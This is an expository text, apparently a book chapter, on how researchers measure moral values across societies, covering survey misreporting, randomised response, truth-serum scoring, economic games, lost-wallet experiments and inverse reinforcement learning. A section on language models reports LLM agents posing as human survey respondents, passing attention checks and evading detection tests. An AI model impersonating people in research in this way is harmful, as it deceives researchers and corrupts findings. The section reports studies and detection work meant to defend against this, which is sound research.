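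## Finding out whether respondents told the truth

A respondent who understands a question may still give a false answer. One cause is social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer others would approve of instead of the true one. Some people want the interviewer to think well of them, and others fear their answers will reach an employer, a relative or the police. In a survey of about 1,200 women in greater Cairo, the political scientists Lisa Blaydes and Rachel Gillum varied whether the interviewer wore a headscarf. Muslim women described themselves as more religious to interviewers who wore one.

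People also hide views because they wrongly think that few others share them. In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what one wants under social pressure. Everyone who hides an unpopular opinion makes it look rarer, which gives others more reason to hide it too. In a 2020 study, Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues anonymously asked young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Eighty-seven per cent said yes, but on average the men guessed that only 63 per cent of the others would.

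### What misreporting does to measures of convergence

When respondents hide their views, the effect on measured agreement between societies depends on whether people in those societies feel pressure to give the same answer. Suppose that 60 per cent of people in one country and 80 per cent in another privately approve of divorce, and that half of those who disagree with their country's prevailing norm pretend to accept it. If the norm in both countries is to approve, 80 and 90 per cent will say they approve, and the measured gap will be 10 percentage points instead of 20. If the norm in the first country is instead to disapprove, only 30 per cent there will say they approve, and the gap will be 60 points.

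| | First country approves | Second country approves | Gap | Chance that two people in the same country disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private views | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 48%, 32% |
| Reported views, if the norm is against divorce in the first country and for it in the second | 30% | 90% | 60 points | 42%, 18% |
| Reported views, if the norm is for divorce in both | 80% | 90% | 10 points | 32%, 18% |

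When two countries have opposite norms about which views are acceptable, respondents who hide their dissent make each country look more united than it is and the two countries look further apart. A shared norm, such as a worldwide reluctance to admit to racial prejudice, exaggerates agreement everywhere. But a norm that conflicts with what most people privately think can make them look more divided than they are. If 90 per cent of a population approve of divorce and half of those who approve hide it, only 45 per cent will report approval, and a society close to consensus will look evenly split.

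A change in social pressure can also look like a change in values. Canadians' answers about homosexuality became much more approving between 2000 and 2020. Some may have changed their minds, while others may only have become more willing to express approval or less willing to express disapproval. Repeating the same direct question, as the World Values Survey does, cannot separate these possibilities.

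### Randomised response, the crosswise model and list experiments

Respondents may not believe a researcher's promise of anonymity. Several methods solve this problem by letting the researcher estimate results for the whole group without being able to learn any individual's answer.

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965. Each respondent spins a pointer where the interviewer cannot see it. With probability *p* it lands on a sensitive statement, such as "I think homosexuality is justifiable", and otherwise on the opposite statement. The respondent says only "yes" or "no" to whichever statement came up. If π is the true share of people who think homosexuality is justifiable, the expected share of "yes" answers is

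λ = *p*π + (1 − *p*)(1 − π),

and solving for π gives the estimator

π = (λ + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1).

If *p* is 0.7 and 40 per cent say "yes", the estimate is (0.4 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.4, or 25 per cent.

The pointer protects respondents by adding noise, which makes the estimate less precise. Its variance is λ(1 − λ) / [*n*(2*p* − 1)²] for *n* respondents. In this example, that is eight times the variance of an estimate from the same number of honest answers to a direct question, so a researcher would need 8,000 respondents to match the precision of 1,000 such answers. A higher *p* would reduce both the noise and the privacy.

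The crosswise model, which Jun-Wu Yu and colleagues introduced in 2008, replaces the pointer with a harmless question. For example, respondents consider the sensitive statement and whether their mother was born in the first three months of the year, then report only whether their two answers are the same or different. Now *p* is the probability of a "yes" to the harmless question, which the researcher knows roughly, and λ is the share of people who answer "the same". The estimator is identical to Warner's.

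In a list experiment, the researcher divides respondents into two groups at random. One group sees, say, four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus the sensitive one. Everybody reports how many statements they agree with, but not which. The difference between the groups' average counts is an estimate of the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, the estimate is about 30 per cent. The method assumes that adding the sensitive statement does not change how people respond to the others, and that people count it honestly. Anyone who agrees with all five reveals that they agree with the sensitive one, so researchers choose the harmless statements so that few people will agree with all of them.

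List experiments also need large samples. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1 and each group has 500 people, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 12 percentage points. With 1,000 honest answers to a direct question, the margin would be under 3 points. Comparisons between countries are even less precise. Using Warner's method with 1,000 people in each of two countries and the figures above, the margin on the gap between them is about 11 points, so the survey could easily miss a real difference of 10 points.

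### How well the indirect methods work

Researchers can safely assume that the method producing the most admissions gets the most honest answers only if nobody admits to something false. They often make this assumption, but checking for false admissions requires knowing the truth.

Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in 2011 on an anti-abortion amendment to the state constitution, then compared the survey estimates with the official result, which was a rejection. Direct questions substantially underestimated the vote against the amendment. The indirect methods came closer, and randomised response was among the least biased. This evidence is unusually relevant because the vote was about a moral issue, although reporting a vote differs from reporting a moral opinion.

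Other results are less encouraging. In 2005, Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues published a meta-analysis of studies in which researchers already knew respondents' true answers. On average, 38 per cent answered falsely under randomised response, compared with 42 per cent in ordinary face-to-face interviews.

The crosswise model can also produce false admissions. In a 2017 study, Marc Höglinger and Andreas Diekmann used it to ask whether people had ever received a donated organ or had a very rare disease. Hardly anyone has, but the estimates were as high as 8 per cent. Random answers could explain this. Half of the people who answer at random will say "the same", and the formula gives an estimate of 50 per cent for any group that answers this way. If nobody has the sensitive trait and 16 per cent of respondents answer at random, the estimate will be 8 per cent. Researchers studying convergence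 could therefore mistake careless answers for hidden dissent from a moral rule that practically everyone accepts.

In 2021, Yuki Atsusaka and Randolph Stevenson proposed correcting for random responses by adding a crosswise question to which the researcher knows the true answer. The researcher uses it to estimate how many people respond at random, then adjusts the estimate for the sensitive question. The adjustment works if people are equally inattentive on both questions.

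Evidence on how much people misreport their views of homosexuality is mixed. Katherine Coffman, Lucas Coffman and Keith Marzilli Ericson compared direct questions with a version of the list experiment among about 2,500 Americans recruited online. People were 67 per cent more likely to disapprove of having an openly gay manager at work in the list experiment than when asked directly. But Jeffrey Lax, Justin Phillips and Alissa Stollwerk used a list experiment in a 2013 national survey and found no overall sign that Americans were exaggerating their support for same-sex marriage. The two studies used different questions and samples, so both results could be right.

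Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor reviewed three decades of list experiments in 2020 and found that the bias was typically less than 10 percentage points and in some areas close to zero. Biases of 10 points in opposite directions would create a gap of 20 points between two countries. The gap between Australia's and Pakistan's latest averages on divorce was equivalent to 59 points, so misreporting of the usual size could not account for most of it. Such misreporting could account for many smaller differences, and the bias may be larger where an honest answer is dangerous.

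### The Bayesian truth serum

Another approach is to pay people for honesty. This seems to require knowing the truth, but the economist and psychologist Drazen Prelec devised a method in 2004 that does not, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents answer a question and also predict what share of people will choose each answer. Someone who chooses answer *k* receives the score

ln(*x*ₖ / *y*ₖ) + α Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln(*z*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ).

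Here *x*ₖ is the actual share of people who chose *k*, and *y*ₖ is the geometric mean of people's predictions of that share. The respondent's own prediction for each answer *j* is *z*ⱼ, and α is a positive number that sets how much accurate predictions count. The part before the plus sign is positive if the chosen answer is surprisingly common, meaning more common than people predicted. The part after it is highest when the respondent's predictions are exactly right.

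Rewarding surprisingly common answers encourages honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence about other people's. Suppose everyone initially thinks it equally likely that 70 per cent or 30 per cent of people approve of euthanasia. A woman who approves should treat her own view as evidence that approval is common, and raise her probability for the 70 per cent case from 0.5 to 0.7. She then predicts 58 per cent approval, while someone who disapproves predicts 42 per cent. Because the average prediction includes those of people who disapprove, she expects it to be below 58 per cent, which would make her true answer surprisingly common.

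If 70 per cent do approve, the average prediction will be about 53 per cent. People who say they approve will score ln(0.70 / 0.53), or 0.28, and those who say they disapprove will score −0.43. If only 30 per cent approve, the scores are reversed. Given her beliefs, the woman can expect to score about 0.07 on average if she tells the truth and −0.22 if she lies.

Prelec proved that in a large enough sample, telling the truth is each respondent's best strategy if everyone else does too. His proof assumes a common prior, which means that people would all have the same beliefs about the spread of opinion if they set aside their own view, as in the example, where everyone began with the same two possibilities.

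The assumption is hard to defend across cultures, because people who grow up in different places have seen different evidence about what others think. Suppose a supporter of euthanasia in a conservative country expects 10 per cent of respondents to share her view, but thinks the average prediction will be 20 per cent because foreigners taking the survey know so little about her country. She then expects to score ln(0.1 / 0.2), or −0.69, for an honest answer and ln(0.9 / 0.8), or 0.12, for pretending to disapprove, so she has an incentive to lie. Researchers can score each country separately, but religious or ethnic groups within a country may also have very different ideas of what people think. A small payment also will not persuade someone to answer honestly if doing so risks arrest.

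Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tested the method by asking more than 2,000 research psychologists about questionable research practices. For some of them, the size of a donation to charity depended on their truth-serum score. In this group 1.7 per cent admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6 per cent of the others. The extra admissions were probably honest, since few scientists would falsely confess to this, but John and her colleagues had no way to check.

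### Fake lie detectors and social desirability scales

In 1971 the psychologists Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described the bogus pipeline, in which researchers attach participants to an impressive machine and falsely tell them that it can detect their real attitudes. People who believe this have less reason to lie. In one early experiment, white American students described Black Americans less favourably when attached to the machine. In 1993 Neal Roese and David Jamieson reviewed 31 such studies and concluded that the procedure reduces socially desirable answers. However, it requires researchers to deceive participants and is impractical for a survey of thousands.

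Social desirability scales are much cheaper. The best known, by Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe, has 33 true-or-false statements about behaviour that is admirable but rare, or bad but common. Respondents get a point, for example, for claiming that they are always courteous, even to disagreeable people. Researchers then exclude high scorers or adjust their other answers statistically.

But some people really are unusually courteous. In 1983, Robert McCrae and Paul Costa compared people's descriptions of their own personalities with their spouses' descriptions of them. Correcting the self-descriptions for social desirability generally did not bring them closer to the spouses' descriptions, and often moved them further away. The social desirability scales were apparently measuring real differences in character as well as exaggeration. Using them to correct a survey of moral values could therefore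 remove some of the differences the survey was meant to measure.

Some people also sincerely believe they are more moral than they are. Randomised response and the other privacy methods cannot correct their answers, because these people are already answering honestly.

### Careless and mischievous respondents

Many false answers have nothing to do with approval, since people may click at random to finish sooner or make things up for fun. Researchers on a large national study gave American adolescents a questionnaire at school and later interviewed many of them at home. Nearly all of those who had claimed to have an artificial limb did not have one. Joseph Robinson-Cimpian showed in 2014 that a few people who answer as a joke can make a minority look very different from everyone else, because these people tend to claim both an unusual identity and extreme behaviour.

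Careless answers distort survey results most when nearly everyone agrees. Suppose that 1 per cent of people think it acceptable to torture animals for fun, and that 5 per cent of respondents answer "yes" or "no" at random. The survey will report 3.5 per cent approval, and more than 70 per cent of the apparent approvers will have answered at random. If carelessness is more common in one country than in another, the survey will also show a moral difference where none exists.

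To find bogus respondents, researchers look for people who finish a survey too quickly, choose the same option every time or fail an instruction such as "select 'disagree' for this item". Pew Research Center reports in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer 2026) that these standard checks miss most of them. Pew therefore tested other checks on 11,114 American adults who had signed up to take online surveys. Ten per cent claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 6 per cent said they used a social media platform that Pew had invented. Eighteen per cent said "yes" to at least one of four such questions.

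Before any screening, 7 per cent of respondents answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions. Removing those who failed a trap question reduced this to 1 per cent. A commercial screening service reduced it to 2 per cent but rejected nearly half of the sample. Keeping only people who matched voter records raised it to 12 per cent, mainly because this removed many genuine respondents who did not want to give their names. People who said they were young or Hispanic were much more likely to fail the trap questions. Mercer thinks many of those who failed had lied about their age or ethnicity too, in which case their answers would distort comparisons between age groups and ethnic groups.

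Respondents can also lie about their country. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes Litman's research on networks of people who take surveys for money. Many apparent bots in American samples were people abroad who spoke little English. A researcher comparing Americans with another nationality could unknowingly include people of that nationality in both samples.

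Fraudulent survey responses created a false trend in religious behaviour. In 2025 the Bible Society reported that monthly church attendance in England and Wales had risen from 8 per cent in 2018 to 12 per cent, with an increase among young people. According to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*, the society withdrew the report after the polling company YouGov found fraudulent responses in its 2024 data. NatCen's *No revival in sight* reports that church attendance in Britain is below its pre-pandemic level.

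### Language models that complete surveys

Most checks for carelessness rely on the assumption that coherent answers come from an attentive person. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that this assumption is no longer safe. The political scientist Sean Westwood built a program in which a language model completed surveys on its own while posing as a person of a given age, education and income. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks. It never claimed to have done anything impossible, and it usually declined when asked to perform tasks that few humans could manage.

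The program could also bias results without giving inconsistent answers. Westwood calculated that adding 10 to 52 false respondents would have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. In two replicated political science experiments, the model identified the study's purpose at least 85 per cent of the time, so it might supply the answers a researcher hopes to find, whether convergence or disagreement.

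Language models could make people's values look more alike even when nobody instructs them to manipulate anything. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) point out that the models' answers tend to vary less than human answers and to reflect Western norms. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) warns that contamination can compress extreme attitudes. Westwood's program, for example, never endorsed two of the statements on a scale measuring desire for chaos, probably because developers train models not to express such views.

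Suppose average support for some value is 0.3 in one country and 0.6 in another, and language models answering in either country average 0.7. If they supply a fifth of the responses in both places, the measured averages become 0.38 and 0.62, and the gap falls from 0.30 to 0.24. In general, a share *r* of such responses reduces the gap by the same share. If *r* rises from one survey wave to the next, the countries will seem to converge even if nobody's values have changed.

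Researchers disagree about how often this happens. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks its members over time. They also distinguish people who get help with a few answers from programs that complete a whole survey. One of these five researchers works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise it. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Andrew Gordon and colleagues studied 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They found that automated programs accounted for 1 per cent or less on every platform except Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where the figure was 11 to 16 per cent. Differences in quality between human respondents mattered far more. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool. Westwood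 told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*) that outsiders could not verify the results because they had no access to the tool.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried 12 tests for detecting AI agents on 211 people whom they watched complete the survey in person. Some tests flagged many of these people, so failing those tests online would have been weak evidence that a respondent was an AI agent. The researchers kept five tests, which together wrongly flagged only 2.4 per cent of the people they had watched. On seven platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been human, because a person who pastes in text can also fail.

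The survey included a question about how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Mechanical Turk respondents rated this 2.33 on average, while people interviewed in person rated it 0.86. After Zhang and colleagues removed the Mechanical Turk respondents who had failed a test, that group's average fell to 1.22, which was not significantly different from the in-person average. The original gap could therefore have come from machine-written answers. But people who let AI take their surveys may sincerely think this is fine, so removing them could also remove a real moral disagreement.

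Partial use of AI seems to be more common than full automation. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in 2025. They suspected that under 10 per cent of respondents on Prolific and over 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk had used AI to help with written answers. Researchers use open-ended explanations to check whether people understood a question, but a model can supply a clear explanation for a respondent who misunderstood it.

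### Current safeguards and their costs

Researchers now combine several kinds of evidence to detect automated responses, including how respondents interact with the survey page and what they write. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine automated systems complete the same survey 40 times each. Every system failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. The systems differed most from 3,242 human respondents in their written answers. However, in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that existing text detectors did little better than chance when a model imitated a whole person. These results are compatible because the average answer from a group of programs can differ clearly from the human average even when many individual answers are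 hard to classify.

Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the tests regularly and trying each new one on verified humans. An expert who knew their tests in advance built a program that the tests never detected. It cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned $1. Such costs may not deter people for long, since three of the systems that Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues tested ran on the researchers' own computer, where the only running cost was electricity.

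Other safeguards control who can take part. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends inviting many people to a preliminary study and keeping only those who give high-quality answers. As with comprehension checks, the drawback is that careful respondents may have different values from everyone else. Pew draws its sample at random from US home addresses and invites people by post. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy estimates that someone running five false accounts could in theory earn $30,000 a month from surveys that anyone can join, while a member of Pew's panel who used AI would earn about $22.

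*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report by a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, lists the number of human respondents among the facts that every study using AI should state. Researchers can also calculate how many false responses it would take to erase a finding. In the earlier example, a reader who knew that a fifth of the responses might be artificial could work out that a measured gap of 0.24 was consistent with a true gap of 0.30.

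Safeguards against false respondents can make genuine respondents less honest. Checking people's identities, recording how they type or interviewing them on video makes it harder for a program to take part, but also gives people with unpopular moral views more reason to hide them. The World Values Survey relies largely on face-to-face interviews, which protect it from automated respondents but expose it to social desirability bias. Researchers can reduce this problem by having one organisation verify identities and another collect the answers, or by using randomised response within an interview. Both methods depend on respondents believing that nobody will connect their names to their answers.

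## Inferring values from what people do

Choices with real consequences are harder to fake than survey answers. Anyone can tell an interviewer that fairness matters, but giving a stranger half a day's wages requires a real sacrifice. Economists have long relied on this advantage. According to the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson developed in the 1930s and 1940s, someone who takes an apple when they could have had a pear prefers the apple. An observer can build a ranking of a person's preferences from many such choices without asking any questions.

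The ranking is only right if people choose what they prefer, though, and it does not include their reasons. Two shop assistants may both return a customer's dropped banknote, one out of concern for the customer and the other for fear of being caught on camera keeping it.

### Sharing money in fifteen societies

In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich found that the Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian Amazon, shared much less money in an experiment than university students in other countries had. To find out whether the Machiguenga were an exception, a team of fieldworkers ran similar experiments in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) describe the results in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*.

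Their main experiment was the ultimatum game. A proposer offers part of a sum of money to an anonymous responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. If both players cared only about money, the responder would accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. The sum was usually worth about a day's wages or more.

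Students offer 40 to 45 per cent on average and refuse offers of 20 per cent about half the time. In the small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 25 per cent among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57 per cent in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling community. Refusal rates also varied widely. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, while the Hadza of Tanzania refused 9 of the 21 offers of 20 per cent or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers above half about as often as offers below half.

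Two features of the societies accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in average offers. People offered more where they took part in markets and lived in larger, more complex communities, and where they had more to gain from cooperating with people outside the family. Age, sex, wealth and schooling did not consistently predict what individuals offered. This is only weak evidence about causes, because the fieldworkers ranked the societies by their own judgment and could not tell whether markets make people share more or whether sharing more makes people likelier to join markets.

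Local customs also seem to have influenced play. Henrich and colleagues suggest that dividing the money reminded the people of Lamalera of dividing a whale, which they do meticulously. In another game, players contribute to a common fund. The Orma of Kenya compared it to the *harambee*, a collection for projects such as a school. Rich Orma are supposed to give more to a *harambee*, and they also gave more in this game. In the ultimatum game, which did not remind the Orma of a *harambee*, wealth made no difference. A single game may therefore measure a rule for one kind of situation rather than how generous someone is in general.

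### Different reasons for the same low offer

Suppose three women each offer a stranger 25 per cent of the money in the ultimatum game. Lucía wants as much money as possible but thinks the stranger will refuse anything less. Marta expects the stranger to accept any offer, and she gives a quarter because she wants the stranger to have something. Rosa would happily give half, but where she lives a large gift puts the recipient in debt to the giver, so she thinks the stranger would refuse it.

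Researchers can tell the three apart by adding two measurements. They can have people play the dictator game, in which the recipient has to take whatever the first player gives, so fear of refusal is no longer a reason to share. They can also ask the players what they expect responders to do, perhaps paying them for accurate predictions.

| | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift | Expected response to 10% | Expected response to 50% |
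|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucía | 25% | 0% | Refuse | Accept |
| Marta | 25% | 25% | Accept | Accept |
| Rosa | 25% | 50% | Accept | Refuse |

Rosa's reason is based on a custom of the Au and Gnau. In their villages, accepting even an unsolicited gift creates a strong obligation to repay it, perhaps at a time or in a form that does not suit the recipient, so people often turn down very large gifts. An outsider could mistake Rosa's restraint for meanness.

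The team played the dictator game in three of the societies.

| Society | Average ultimatum offer | Average dictator gift | Ultimatum offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orma | 44% | 31% | 2 of 56 |
| Tsimane | 37% | 32% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza | 33% | 20% | 13 of 55 |

The Orma offered seven percentage points more than the Tsimane in the ultimatum game but gave about the same amount in the dictator game. The two peoples may therefore differ more in what they expect from responders than in how much they want to give. The Hadza gave less in both games. They share meat extensively in daily life, but many look for ways to avoid sharing, and some hunters wait until dark to sneak meat into camp.

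Beliefs are harder to study after the fact. In most societies where the researchers could estimate the offer that would earn a proposer the most money, average offers were higher than that. These offers may have been generous, but Henrich and colleagues found that many of them would also make sense for a selfish proposer who was very pessimistic about refusals. Asking proposers what they expected would have helped, but the researchers instead inferred the range of possible beliefs from how responders had behaved. If a woman offers 40 per cent and thinks responders would refuse 20 per cent half the time, she expects to keep 60 per cent with the higher offer and an average of 40 per cent with the lower one, so money alone explains her choice. If she is sure they would accept 20 per cent, she is giving up 20 per cent of the money for some other reason.

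One weakness of the dictator game is that the experimenter knew what each player had done, even though the players did not know who their partners were. Gifts may therefore reflect social desirability bias, as survey answers can, although a gift costs the player more.

### Lost wallets in 40 countries

People who do not know they are in an experiment have no reason to perform for the researchers. In *Civic honesty around the globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) had assistants hand in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels and other institutions in 355 cities across 40 countries. The researchers then recorded whether the employee who took each wallet contacted its owner, whose email address was inside.

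Employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets that contained no money and 51 per cent of those that contained a small sum, according to the University of Michigan. In three countries the researchers also tried a larger sum, about $94, and employees reported 72 per cent of those wallets. These countries may differ from the rest, so this figure is not directly comparable with the worldwide ones. Money made reporting more likely in 38 countries, and Discover names Mexico and Peru as the exceptions. Neither professional economists nor members of the public had predicted this.

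The researchers explain the result by people's reluctance to see themselves as thieves, which grows with the sum. They also tested for concern about the owner by leaving a key out of some wallets. A key is useless to anyone else, so an employee who cares only about not stealing has no more reason to return a wallet with a key than one without. Employees reported wallets with a key more often, which suggests that they had both motives.

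Countries also differed greatly in how many wallets employees reported. Switzerland and Norway were near the top and China was last. This comparison assumes that an honest employee in any country would send an email. In *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China but also recorded whether employees had kept the wallet safe for the owner to recover. About as few employees sent emails as in the original study, but the recovery rate indicated much greater honesty.

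The replication confirmed the low rate of emails but cast doubt on what that rate means, although China Daily (2023) reported that it had debunked the original paper. Yang and colleagues think that people in more collectivist cultures may give priority to guarding a wallet over contacting its owner. When they reanalysed the data from the 40 countries, they found fewer emails in more collectivist countries. Within China, employees in more collectivist provinces were more likely to have kept the wallet safe. The low rate may also reflect a preference for other ways of making contact. Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs to consider local norms*, found that Chinese participants were much more likely to put a WeChat contact than an email address on their own belongings.

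Suppose that 80 per cent of employees in each of two countries look after the wallet for its owner. If 90 per cent of that group send an email in one country and 30 per cent in the other, the researchers will record honesty rates of 72 and 24 per cent. Questionnaires have the same problem when measurement invariance fails.

The finding about money is less vulnerable, because it comes from comparing wallets within each country. If adding money raises the share of employees who look after the wallet from 60 to 80 per cent in both countries, the email rate rises from 54 to 72 per cent in the first and from 18 to 24 per cent in the second. The researchers would get the direction right in both countries but underestimate the effect in the second.

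Keeping a wallet safe is not a perfect sign of honesty either. An employee may put it in a drawer and forget it, or may intend to keep it if nobody comes. Emailing the owner is better evidence that the employee wanted to return the wallet, though not emailing is poor evidence that they didn't.

### Locally named virtues and honest play

Researchers can rely less on their own idea of honesty by first asking people what they admire. In a 2018 study, the anthropologist Benjamin Purzycki and colleagues asked more than 600 people at eight field sites to list what makes someone good or bad. The participants, who included foragers, herders and people who depended entirely on markets, then played a game in which they could cheat without anyone finding out.

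Each player had 30 coins and two cups, one for a distant stranger of the same religion and the other for the player or someone in the local community. For each coin, the player silently chose a cup and rolled a die with two colours. The colour determined whether the coin went in the chosen cup or the other one. Honest players put 15 coins in each cup on average, but anyone could cheat by pretending to have chosen differently.

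People who had mentioned honesty or dishonesty in their lists were slightly more likely to play by the rules. Religious beliefs predicted honest play better than the lists did. The researchers could not tell whether people were more honest in communities where more people named these qualities.

We would expect a weak relationship even if values mattered a great deal. The game is a noisy measure, because an honest player's total varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2.7 coins, so someone who gives the stranger 12 coins may not have cheated. The first thing a person mentions is also a poor guide to what they care about most. A player who cheats in favour of a neighbour may value honesty but value loyalty more.

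### Many combinations of values and decision processes

In all these studies, researchers see behaviour and want to know the values behind it. Between the two is a decision process, which includes the person's beliefs, habits and mistakes as well as their reasoning. We can write this as

π = *p*(*R*),

where π is what the person does in every situation, *R* is how much they value each option in each situation, and *p* is the process that turns values into behaviour. Researchers can observe only π. This is an especially severe case of the identification problem.

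Computer scientists call the task of recovering *R* inverse reinforcement learning. It can be useful for predicting or imitating behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Google used data from 110 million trips to estimate what travellers want from a route, which improved the quality of its recommendations by 16 to 24 per cent. But a model can predict people's choices even if the *R* it recovers doesn't match their values.

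*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a person's behaviour alone cannot rule out any set of values. For any behaviour π and any values *R*, some process *p* produces that behaviour from those values. One such process produces π whatever the values are, which is enough to prove the result.

Behavior alone therefore cannot show whether two people's values have converged. Even if we knew what each person would do in every situation, we could assign them identical values and attribute every difference in their behavior to their decision processes. We could also assign them opposite values. More observations would not help, because the proof already assumes this complete knowledge of their behavior.

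Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit the data, does not work either. Suppose a clerk receives a lost wallet and can email the owner, keep the wallet safe or take the money. He keeps it safe. Each row of this table fits what he did.

| Decision process | Value of emailing | Value of keeping it safe | Value of taking the money |
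|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the option he values most | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chooses the option he values least | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Keeps wallets safe whatever he values | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses the best option that occurs to him, and emailing does not | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Chooses the worst option that occurs to him, and emailing does not | −3 | −2 | 0 |

If the explanation in the first row is right, the clerk would rather not send an email. If the fourth is right, he would be grateful for a reminder of the email address. If the last is right, he most wants to take the money but keeps acting against his own goals.

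Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce the clerk's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The first three rows are barely longer than that description. The first row, for example, adds only that he values whatever he does and does what he values. The fourth row also has to specify which options occur to him and when, so a preference for simplicity counts against it. The last row reverses the signs in the fourth and is about equally simple, so we cannot even use simplicity to tell whether the clerk likes or dislikes returning wallets.

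The claim that a sensible account of a real person would be more complex than the empty ones is unproved but plausible, because human errors are intricate. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values and errors would need many such details.

Nobody would believe the last row of the table. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we reject it because of assumptions we bring to the data, which they call normative assumptions. One is that people do not systematically choose what they like least. Asking the clerk what he values also requires such assumptions, because speaking is behaviour too, and we have to assume something about how his answers relate to his values.

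People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. Researchers from two cultures could therefore watch the same people and infer different values.

### Assumptions about human error

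Researchers commonly assume that people make random mistakes but make worse ones less often. In the standard version, the probability of choosing option *a* is proportional to e^(β*R*(*a*)), where *R*(*a*) is the option's value to the person and β measures how reliably they choose what they value. Suppose a clerk handles 100 wallets, emailing the owner 60 times, keeping the wallet safe 30 times and taking the money 10 times. Emailing is then worth ln(60/30)/β, or 0.69/β, more to him than keeping the wallet safe. Keeping it safe is worth ln(30/10)/β, or 1.10/β, more to him than taking the money.

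This model rules out most of the rows in the table, but it fails when mistakes are systematic. If emailing never occurs to the clerk, the model will imply that he dislikes it. In 2015, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman addressed this by building specific errors into the model, such as overweighting immediate rewards, and estimating them together with the person's preferences. This works if the researchers have included the right errors. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that researchers can mistake beliefs or constraints for values if their model leaves out something relevant. A driver who avoids the motorway may like country roads or may be unable to afford the toll.

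*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what we can infer from someone who is still discovering what they like. If we know only that the person's choices become nearly as good as always picking the best option, we can learn which option is best for them but not how they value the others. If they keep making random mistakes of the standard kind, we can use the frequency of each mistake to infer how they value every option relative to the rest. Two people who always make the same choice could therefore still disagree about how the remaining options compare.

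### Changing the situation

Even if people make no systematic mistakes, their behaviour in one setting may fit several sets of values. For example, a woman might help her neighbours repair their houses after storms, in a village where anyone who helps one year receives help the next. She might value giving help, at 1 unit, or she might value only receiving it. If she counts next year's benefits at 90 per cent of this year's, receiving help would have to be worth 1/0.9, or about 1.11 units, to influence her choice equally. As long as she stays in the village, she will behave the same way in either case.

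This is an instance of a general theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). However much data observers have, they can always move value between an act and its later consequences without changing the predicted behaviour. Researchers can add a rule that selects one set of values, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, but the rule may select the wrong one.

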